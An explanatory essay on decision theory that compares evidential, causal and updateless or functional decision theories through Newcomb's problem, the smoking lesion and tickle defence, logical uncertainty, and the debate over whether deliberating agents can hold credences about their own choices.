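# Updateless decision theory and an agent's own reasoning as evidence

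## Two standard decision theories and where an agent's own reasoning enters

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. Its models describe the agent by its credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The conditional probability of B given A, written Cr(B | A), is the agent's credence in B on the supposition that A is true. It equals Cr(A and B) divided by Cr(A), so it is undefined when Cr(A) is zero.

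Most textbook problems concern uncertainty about the outside world, such as tomorrow's weather or an opponent's cards. But an agent that decides by reasoning also learns about itself as it reasons. For example, it may learn which option it leans toward or what it will probably do. Decision theories disagree about how the agent should use such facts, and much of this disagreement comes from an older one about how to compute expected utility.

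### Two ways to compute expected utility

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing without studying is worth 5 to her and passing after studying is worth 1; failing without studying is worth −2 and failing after studying −8. She is better off not having studied whether she passes or fails, but this doesn't settle what she should do, because studying makes passing more likely. Suppose her credence that she will pass is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

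The correction does not settle why the weights should vary with the act. The reason may be that the act is evidence about how things stand, or only that it influences how things stand. Both answers give the same numbers for the student, but in other cases the numbers differ, so each answer leads to a different theory.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

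EDT value of A = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S of the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The philosopher David Lewis put this in a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out alongside several rivals:

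CDT value of A = Σ Cr(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its act. A rough example is "She will pass if she studies and fail if she doesn't." The student's act doesn't influence which of these hypotheses is true, so each one gets her unconditional credence. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) says that EDT uses the expected utility given that the agent takes the act, while CDT uses the expected utility if an outside intervention were to set the act. On both theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. According to Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, they differ on which facts to hold fixed while comparing acts.

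### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories recommend different choices is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The agent's utility is the amount of money it receives.

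| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the weights depend on the act. Given that the agent one-boxes, its credence that the million is there is 0.99; given that it two-boxes, 0.01. So:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

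EDT recommends one box by a wide margin, and would still recommend it if the predictor were much less accurate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

For CDT, the contents of the box are among the things that the act cannot influence. Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The same p applies to both acts:

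- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing's expected payoff is exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing's, whatever p is. At p = 0.5, the expected payoffs are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing; at p = 0.99, they are $990,000 and $991,000.

Those who favour taking one box point out that nearly everyone who did so left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Those who favour taking both answer that the million was already in the one-boxers' closed box before they chose. The textbook chapter compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. It also supposes that a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the closed box. This friend would advise taking both boxes whether the closed one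 was full or empty. According to Neal, fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

### Four things an agent can learn from inside

The EDT calculation above skipped a step by treating the predictor's 99% accuracy with people in general as the agent's own credence. EDT uses the agent's credence given the act and everything else the agent knows, including what it knows about itself. Neal makes it an explicit condition of the problem that nothing the agent knows, including a felt leaning or the progress of its deliberation, should change its credence that the prediction is right, given the act.

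That condition fails easily, as in an example Neal takes from a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. A graduate student in philosophy meets a predictor with a 99% record, who asked her only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the closed box is empty. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes, which gets her $1,000 instead of nothing.

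In that case, a biographical fact revealed the answer. Facts that come up during deliberation can have a similar effect, and it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Suppose the predictor only detects which choice each person is inclined to make on arrival, and 99% of people go on to act as they are inclined. An agent that notices in itself an inclination to take one box can infer that the million is there, whatever it goes on to do. Given that inclination, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so two-boxing is better even under EDT. The inclination screens off the act from the contents of the box, meaning that once the agent knows its inclination, the act gives no further evidence about what the box contains. Inclinations may need separate treatment for this reason. Defenders of EDT also apply this idea to the "smoking lesion", a case where a gene causes both smoking and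 cancer.

An agent's act credence is its credence, while still deliberating, that it will perform a given act. If its act credence for one-boxing is q, its credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing should be 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.98q. The p in the CDT calculation therefore changes as the agent deliberates. This doesn't affect the CDT ranking in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing's expected payoff is $1,000 higher at every p, but it can change the ranking in problems where neither act is better in every state. In EDT, if the agent is certain it will not one-box, the probabilities conditional on one-boxing are undefined, because calculating them means dividing by zero. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids this by requiring the agent's model of itself to give every act a nonzero probability. Act credences may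 need their own treatment because they both affect the comparison of acts and depend on it.

Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor made its forecast by running a copy of it. The output of the agent's decision algorithm is then a single mathematical fact that appears in both the forecast and the choice. In the general problem stated in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a program with source code S receives an input X and must return an output Y, and every other program that calls S on X will receive the same Y. The Alignment Forum entry *Newcomb's Problem* describes a family of theories on which the agent should decide as though it were choosing this output wherever it appears, and should therefore one-box. The output may need separate treatment because the agent seems to settle it by deciding, even where its physical act has no influence on the forecast.

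Neal also reaches one-boxing in this case, but through causal reasoning. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. A participant who believes the simulation would be conscious can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and if they are the simulation, their choice causes the million to be put in the box. The answer therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the predictor achieves its 99% accuracy, which the problem usually doesn't specify.

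Last, the agent can learn the result of a calculation. Neal imagines a participant who resolves to take one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. The participant knows the number but has never added up the digits, so until it does, the rule works much like a coin toss for it. The total resembles an observation because no one's decision affects it. But a predictor could have done the same calculation, so a calculated result may need different treatment from an ordinary observation.

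### Logical uncertainty

The participant who hasn't yet added up the digits has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that mathematics settles but the agent has not worked out. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes it as uncertainty about what a known computation will output and contrasts it with uncertainty about the physical world.

An example from Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows the difference. Someone without a calculator would reasonably have a credence of one half that the third digit from the left of 758,439 × 990,452 is odd. The product is 751,197,424,428, so that digit is necessarily 1, which is odd. The person could have found this out by doing the multiplication, without observing anything new.

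Ordinary probability theory rules out that credence of one half, because it requires credence 1 in whatever follows logically from what the agent already accepts. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that credences meeting this standard must give probability 1 to the actual output of every computation that eventually halts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent with such credences already knows what it will do if it knows its own source code. Every other act then has credence zero, and EDT's conditional probabilities for those acts become 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant add that dropping the requirement doesn't remove the difficulty, because a limited reasoner may still work out its own act. But without the requirement, an agent can know its own code and still be unsure of its choice, just as a person can know two numbers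 and be unsure of their product.

Altair imagines two calculating machines that both perform this multiplication correctly, one built by Mayan engineers and the other in Song Dynasty China, with no contact between the two civilisations. A model that contains only physical causes treats the two outputs as independent. Someone using that model who saw an odd third digit on the Chinese machine would keep a credence of one half that the Mayan machine shows an even one, when the credence should drop to zero. Adding each machine's physical state to the model doesn't help, because the model still treats the outputs as independent once those states are known. The outputs are logically dependent. They agree because both follow from the same computation, and neither causes the other. A program and the copy that a predictor runs are related in the same way.

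### Acts and policies

So far the agent has been choosing an act. It could instead choose a policy, which maps every input it might receive to an output. In Newcomb's problem as described above, the only input is the sight of the two boxes, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. The two choices can differ when the agent might learn different things before it acts.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob minimizes his own losses by announcing his true credence, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. The question is whether Alice should show the card when it is Low.

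As a choice of act, showing the card is easily the better option. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, the best she can hope for is that Bob can't tell which card she has and announces one half, which costs her 25 cents.

The choice looks different when Alice is choosing a policy, because what she would do with a Low card affects what Bob can infer when she shows nothing. If she shows Low cards and hides High ones, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High. She then loses nothing half the time and a dollar the other half, or 50 cents on average. Each of the two cards can be shown or hidden, so there are four policies. Three of them let Bob work out the card every time and cost Alice 50 cents on average. Only never showing the card keeps Bob's probability that it is High at one half, and this policy costs her 25 cents whichever card she draws. Before the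 draw, Alice would want to commit to it, but once she holds a Low card, she could save 25 cents by showing it.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's proposal, the agent follows the policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure for one version of UDT. The agent first scores every mapping from inputs to outputs without using any input, and only then looks up what the best mapping prescribes for the input it has received. Alice's input was a card, but an inclination she notices in herself or a digit she has just worked out could also be an input. In each case she would face the same question as with the Low card, whether to choose her response using the credences she had before learning the input or the ones she has now.

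## Whether one's own choice is evidence about hidden causes

An agent that notices its own inclination may learn from it what the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresaw, and its choice then adds no evidence. Defenders of EDT use the same idea to answer the best-known objection to their theory, in which an act and an illness share a hidden cause.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion thought experiment, smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion (a gene in some versions) that causes cancer and separately makes them more likely to smoke. Someone who knows this slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and strongly prefers not to get cancer. Should they smoke?

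CDT recommends smoking, because the person's choice can't change whether they have the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smokers have the lesion more often than nonsmokers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone agrees abstaining is the wrong advice. That makes the case more awkward for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where intuitions are divided.

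David Lewis objected that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". As Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT recommends acts because they are good news, even if another act would have better effects. If a hidden cause produces both smoking and cancer, a person who abstains from smoking gives up a small pleasure without lowering their risk of cancer.

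Some numbers make the objection, and the reply to it, easier to follow. Suppose that the lesion has a prior probability of 0.2. People with the lesion feel an urge to smoke with probability 0.9, and people without it with probability 0.1. Those who feel the urge smoke with probability 0.8, and those who don't smoke with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 people, we would expect:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
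|---|---|---|
| Lesion and urge | 144 | 36 |
| Lesion, no urge | 2 | 18 |
| Urge, no lesion | 64 | 16 |
| Neither | 72 | 648 |

Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, or about 0.52. Of the 718 abstainers, 54 have it, or about 0.08. Suppose smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −100, and the lesion always causes cancer and is its only cause. For someone whose credences match these frequencies, EDT values smoking at about −51 and abstaining at about −8. CDT uses the same credence in the lesion for both acts, so it values smoking exactly 1 higher than abstaining.

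### The tickle defence

The EDT calculation leaves out evidence the person probably has. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and the person can tell whether they have that urge, they should take this into account before comparing the acts.

Of the 260 people who feel the urge, 208 smoke and 52 abstain. The lesion is present in 144 of the smokers and 36 of the abstainers, a proportion of about 0.69 in each group. Noticing the urge is therefore evidence of the lesion, but the person's choice adds no further evidence. The EDT values are now about −68 for smoking and −69 for abstaining, so EDT recommends smoking. Someone who notices that they have no urge has a credence of about 0.03 in the lesion whichever act they consider, and should also smoke if they would enjoy it at all.

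This is the tickle defence of EDT, named for the felt urge, or "tickle". It assumes that the hidden cause works through the agent's desires and that the agent can detect those desires by introspection. The agent's beliefs about the cause are what matter here, since EDT works with the agent's credences. If both assumptions hold, the desire screens off the act from the hidden cause, and EDT and CDT agree. The philosopher Arif Ahmed endorses the defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book-length case for EDT. Weirich (2015) lists it among the book's main topics in a review with the same title.

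The urge screens off smoking from the lesion only if the lesion affects smoking solely through the urge. Suppose instead that, among people who feel the urge, those with the lesion smoke with probability 0.9 and those without it with probability 0.6. For someone who has noticed the urge, smoking raises the credence in the lesion to about 0.77 and abstaining lowers it to 0.36. Since the act provides evidence about the lesion beyond what the urge provides, EDT again recommends abstaining.

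Bas van Fraassen suggested a case of this sort, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the person isn't choosing whether to smoke, only whether to try. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying to smoke, and Schwarz thinks this is right. But the reply only covers causes that interfere after the decision. A lesion might affect the decision itself, for instance by changing how a person weighs an urge they have already noticed.

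### From urges to reasons

The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a more general defence that would cover such influences. In place of a felt urge, he used a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) sets out and examines this defence in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

Eells assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that the person believes this and knows what their beliefs and desires are by the time they choose, so the act gives them no further evidence about the hidden cause. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, gave a version of this argument without a common cause. An agent acts on the credences and utilities it has at the end of deliberation, so Jeffrey argued that once it knows these, its act provides no further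 information.

In Newcomb's problem, the argument seems to imply that EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows them too, then the agent's credence that the million is there should be the same whichever act it considers, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

But an EDT agent will two-box only if the screening off is almost complete. The gap is the agent's credence that the million is there given one-boxing, minus its credence given two-boxing. One-boxing's EDT value exceeds two-boxing's by $1,000,000 times the gap, minus $1,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the gap starts at 0.98. If self-knowledge reduced it to 0.01, one-boxing's value would still be $9,000 higher. Two-boxing has the higher value only when the gap is below 0.001.

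Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation may not get that far. In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently has the higher EDT value, and the gap shrinks to zero as the agent approaches certainty about either act. An undecided agent with a large gap therefore moves towards one-boxing. This narrows the gap until it reaches 0.001, where the two acts are tied and deliberation stops. Any further move towards one-boxing would make two-boxing look better and push the agent back, so the agent remains almost, but not fully, certain that it will take one box. An agent that starts out nearly certain of two-boxing ends up taking both.

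Huttegger objects that the agent has no reason to stop thinking just because the two acts are tied, since the gap shows that it could still learn something relevant. In his alternative model, the gap keeps shrinking as the agent learns about its own attitudes, even during a tie. It soon falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act, and the agent grows certain that it will take both boxes. Because the model assumes that self-examination tends to close the gap, it shows only that the metatickle defence can work as a process of deliberation.

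Huttegger grants that the gap may stay open if an agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent itself can discover. An agent following EDT may then still take one box. Huttegger argues that such an agent lacks "integrity", meaning that it doesn't think its choice rests purely on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts. This is an uncomfortable position, but Huttegger doesn't call it irrational.

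### Agents that don't know what they want

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence shows that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that a decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational, such as those who can't quite tell before they act how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that any decision theory idealises, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of EDT and CDT. An agent guided by either theory needs access to the credences and utilities that go into the calculation.

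Ahmed, following Paul Horwich, similarly argues that an agent without full information about its credences and utilities couldn't apply decision theory at all. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best relative to its actual beliefs and desires. An agent could do this every time without any knowledge of what those beliefs and desires are.

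One of Ahmed's two further replies is that deliberation itself would reveal the hidden desire, since a person who decides to smoke becomes confident that they will smoke and can infer the desire from that. Schwarz answers that this inference comes too late. If the person is already certain they will smoke, the EDT value of not smoking is undefined. If they are only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

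The other reply is an argument by contradiction. Suppose EDT tells the person to abstain. Suppose also that they know smoking would be the worse news, and know that if they abstain it will be for this reason. Then abstaining shows only that they respond to news as EDT recommends, which isn't evidence about whether they have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news after all.

Schwarz describes a case in which a gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, while everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The person lacks the gene but doesn't know it, and can't tell by introspection how strong their desire is. Since all carriers smoke, abstaining would be excellent evidence of not having the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, though it looks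 all right to him. If it is coherent, EDT gives bad advice there and the tickle defence can't help.

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes an agent of this kind in more detail. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) Demski thinks the original smoking lesion problem is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if these people follow EDT and EDT tells them not to smoke, it's unclear why they would smoke.

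Demski's agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no information about its utility function. The other combines those beliefs with the utility function to evaluate acts, and the first part can't observe this calculation. Half of the robots love smoking and half don't, and none of them knows which kind it is. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not.

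| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

For a smoke-lover that follows CDT, the probability of destruction is 0.5 whatever it does. Smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, so it smokes.

Now suppose all the robots follow EDT, except that each occasionally picks an act at random, so that smoking never has probability zero. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than other robots, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and a smoke-lover would prefer to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would almost prove that the robot was a smoke-lover, and abstaining would look far better. The stable frequency is between these extremes. A commenter on the post calculated that, with equal numbers of both kinds, smoke-lovers smoke about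 1.5 times as often as the others. If the others smoke by accident once in a thousand choices, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times in a thousand. A robot that smokes then has a 0.6 chance of being a smoke-lover, and both acts are worth about −50 to a smoke-lover.

So EDT smoke-lovers almost never smoke, although smoking would give each of them 10 extra units of utility at no risk. They can't use the tickle defence, because they can't introspect. Demski takes the case as support for the more general idea that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could condition on every input to its decision. Where it can't, in his view, CDT corrects the error by ignoring correlations that those inputs would have screened off. He concedes that the robots are badly designed, and that the conclusion may depend on the particular kind of ignorance he gave them.

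Johannes Treutlein replied that the same ignorance can make CDT choose badly. In his version, the robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it sick, a harm of 100 units, so it gains 10 if the hunter destroys it first and otherwise ends up with −90. Smoking is worth −100 to any other robot, and abstaining is worth 0 to all of them. A CDT smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy. It values smoking at about 10 and smokes. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, EDT gets the better result.

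Treutlein argued that the robots calculate incorrectly. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one, but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If each robot used the utilities it would have under each hypothesis, both kinds would do the same calculation, and their acts would not be evidence of which kind they were.

Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword that helps good people and curses evil ones. Someone who doesn't know which they are, and thinks most people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and infer that they are good, but the commenter thought the problem doesn't supply this information. Even without this feeling, someone using EDT would infer that anyone who takes the sword is almost certainly good, because evil people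 have no reason to take it.

Demski thought a good theory should use this information without treating the act as a way of controlling one's utility function. His first attempt compared each act with its alternative, using the credences that the act would support. Treutlein showed that this rule could still require the smoke-lover in his case to abstain, and Demski agreed. Neither claimed to have a rule that handles both cases.

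### Paying for better news

The smoking robots depend on an odd design, and the right choice in Newcomb's problem remains controversial. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to prove it. Other theories, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), also recommend taking one box, but without managing the news. In FDT, an agent chooses as if setting the output of the function it computes, wherever that function is computed. So one-boxing alone doesn't show that a theory recommends managing the news.

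In one thought experiment, captors hold a man called John and toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light in any later round is also red. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

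Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that decides which round's light is dim and which is bright. This avoids a dispute about how people should update when they may have the same experience twice. Suppose John sees a dim red light, and imagine 2,000 prisoners in his situation, 1,000 for each result of the first coin. If none of them ever pays, 900 of those whose coin landed tails will see a dim red light at some point, and so will 100 of those whose coin landed heads. The probability of torture given a dim red light is therefore 0.9. If they all pay whenever they see red, the numbers are 945 and 145, and the probability falls to about 0.867.

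Under EDT, John should therefore pay, as long as the difference matters more to him than a dollar or two. But the captors torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners either way. Paying only turns some green lights red, so a red light means less. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his money, because his decision doesn't affect how the coin landed.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Each warning would then be less alarming, but the customer would have just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend paying that fee in advance, but someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn they had paid it. John is in a similar position, because paying now is evidence that he paid, or will pay, in the other round.

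The tickle defence doesn't apply here. In the smoking lesion, the act is evidence because it comes from a desire, and an agent that knows the desire can disregard the act. In John's case, the choice itself matters because he makes the same one in both rounds. EDT's defenders also can't argue, as they can in Newcomb's problem, that people who follow it end up better off. Prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and they are poorer.

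Isaacs and Levinstein trace the fault to how EDT weights facts that the act can't influence. It uses their probability given the act, which can make an act look worthwhile even when it changes only how bad the agent's evidence looks. They think John's case shows this more clearly than XOR blackmail, an earlier problem for EDT, because it needs no exotic predictor. John's case does need memory loss, but they note that twins who are sure to choose alike would work equally well.

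They also acknowledge that EDT would probably give a different answer if it accepted only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that still look best by causal standards once the agent supposes it has decided on them. They are sceptical of this repair because in some problems no act is ratifiable.

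## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

In Newcomb's problem, an agent with an act credence for one-boxing can work out how likely the million is to be there. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have such a credence, or should have one, while still deliberating. Isaac Levi called this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and his *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends it against critics.

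Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among several acts doesn't give any of them a credence of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no credences at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis, which covers only the acts the agent is choosing among now. Observers can still predict what the agent will do, and in Levi's view the agent can predict what it will choose next week.

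Even so, the strong thesis affects many other credences. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence that the million is there equals 0.01 + 0.98q, where q is its act credence for one-boxing. If the first credence is 0.6, q must be about 0.602. An agent that can't have an act credence therefore can't have a credence about the contents of the box. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an everyday example. A man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the strong thesis is true, he can't have a credence that she will worry.

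### The arguments from uselessness and from betting

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent does not use act credences, its credences about which act it will choose, to make a decision. An agent compares acts by asking what would result from each and how much it would like those results. A student deciding whether to study for an exam needs a credence that she will pass if she studies, but she does not need a credence that she will study. Spohn concluded that models of decision making should leave act credences out.

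Spohn's other argument is about betting. Many theorists measure a credence by the bets a person would accept. Someone who would pay up to $70 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. The ratio of price to prize is called the betting rate. At small stakes, a person should respond the same way to two bets on rain that have the same rate.

Bets on one's own acts work differently, as two bets from Rabinowicz show. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to stay in, which is worth 10 to her, or go out, which is worth 6. Someone offers her a bet that she will go out. The table gives her total payoff with no bet and with each of two possible bets.

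| | Stay in | Go out |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 10 | 6 |
| Bet costing 10 and paying 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Bet costing 4 and paying 6 | 6 | 8 |

Both bets have a betting rate of two thirds. If the bookmaker offers only the first, she should take it and go out, because winning gains her 5 and going out loses her only 4. If he offers only the second, she should decline it and stay in. She would also accept a bet that cost 90 and paid 95, which on an outside event would make sense only for someone about 95% sure of winning. The bet gives her a reason to go out, so her accepting it doesn't show how likely she thought she was to go out before the offer. Spohn inferred that she has no credence about whether she will go out.

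Levi's version uses a bet on the act the agent already prefers. Suppose the bet pays 15 if the woman stays in. At a price of 14, taking the bet and staying in gives her 11, her best result. She gains at any price below 15 and loses nothing at 15, so her fair betting rate for staying in is 1. If this rate is her credence, she is certain that she will stay in. But Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for an agent who is certain she won't perform it. Going out would then not be an option, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi rejects the credences that led to it.

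Levi claims that an agent can't use credences about its own acts to calculate expected utilities, and that this makes them useless in deliberation. He doesn't claim that an agent with such credences contradicts itself.

### Which premises the critics reject

Rabinowicz, Hájek and the philosopher James Joyce all deny that a credence must match a betting rate. Hájek notes that he is highly confident of falling asleep on any given night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop, so the bet would change the credence it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz argues that bets on one's own acts have the same defect. Joyce concluded in 2002 that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses this conclusion.

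Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that could in principle measure an agent's credences about her own choices. The woman agrees either to buy or to sell a bet that she will go out, and the other party decides which. Buying would give her a reason to go out and selling a reason to stay in, so her incentives don't change as long as she has no idea which it will be. Suppose her credence that she will go out is 0.3, and the bet pays 10 if she does. At a price of 3, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At a price of 4 she would expect to lose 1 by buying, and at a price of 2 she would expect to lose 1 by selling. If she judges the agreement by the worse of the two possibilities, she will accept it only at a price of 3, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because people usually have some idea of what the other party wants.

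Rabinowicz also objects that the woman's willingness to bet and stay in doesn't show that she would take the bet if she considered it alone. If she had any doubt that she would stay in, she could only lose money by paying 15 for a chance to win 15. Levi replies that she is choosing the bet and the act together, so this doubt doesn't arise. If she considered the bet alone, she would be predicting her act rather than deciding on it. This seems a fair reply, but it doesn't answer the first objection. Levi accepts that his conclusion depends on treating betting rates as credences.

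Hájek rejects two more of Levi's premises. Rational agents needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, because they may have evidence that they sometimes choose irrationally. And someone who is certain they won't order white wine can still order it, so ordering it remains an option in the ordinary sense. Hájek adds that an agent certain of choosing the best act may not have worked out which act that is. An ideal reasoner would know immediately, and so would have nothing to deliberate about.

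Rabinowicz disputed the claim that act credences are useless, suggesting that an agent can use them to save time by giving little thought to options it is unlikely to take. Act credences also help explain why an agent sometimes changes its mind when it notices which way it is leaning. Spohn answered that decision theory isn't a theory of how agents deliberate. Joyce agreed with Spohn that act credences don't justify anything, since "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. But he thought they were needed to explain how decisions cause acts. An agent that sees an act as under its control believes that deciding on the act will bring it about, and in Joyce's account this requires credences about both the decision and the act.

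The strong thesis also conflicts with the usual rules for changing credences. Hájek imagines a diner who, in the afternoon, has a credence of one half that he will drink red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, he must lose this credence when he starts deliberating at seven and gain a new one once he has decided. The usual rules allow credences to change only in response to evidence, and he gained none by starting to deliberate.

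In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common in any reasoner that takes time to update. Their example is Miss Marple, who is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She discovers new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting her credence that afternoon as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't have a new one yet. The comparison isn't exact, because Marple has new evidence and the diner doesn't, so Liu and Price need a further reason why deliberation alone should suspend a credence.

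### Epistemic freedom and ten broken resolutions

Joyce keeps act credences but claimed in 2007 that a deliberating agent that regards itself as free need not match them to the evidence it had beforehand, such as its past record. He built on David Velleman's idea of epistemic freedom, which concerns beliefs that make themselves true. Suppose a woman knows that she will go for a run if she believes she will, and won't if she believes she won't. Adopting either belief will give her good evidence for it. According to Velleman, she can therefore justifiably adopt either one, whatever her earlier evidence. For Joyce, making a decision involves adopting a belief of this kind.

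A history of failure is a good test of this idea. Suppose a woman has joined a gym ten times, each time resolving to go every week and giving up within a month. She is now considering joining again. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives her a 1 in 12 chance of keeping the resolution this time. Membership costs $120 and would be worth $600 to her if she kept going, and nothing otherwise. Judging by her record, she can expect a benefit of $50, for a net loss of $70. If she could disregard the record and believe that she will keep going, she would expect a net gain of $480.

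Joyce's claim doesn't permit this, because it applies only to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and regards as depending entirely on its decision. Whether she exercises in two months will depend on what she decides then, so she should use her record when deciding whether to join.

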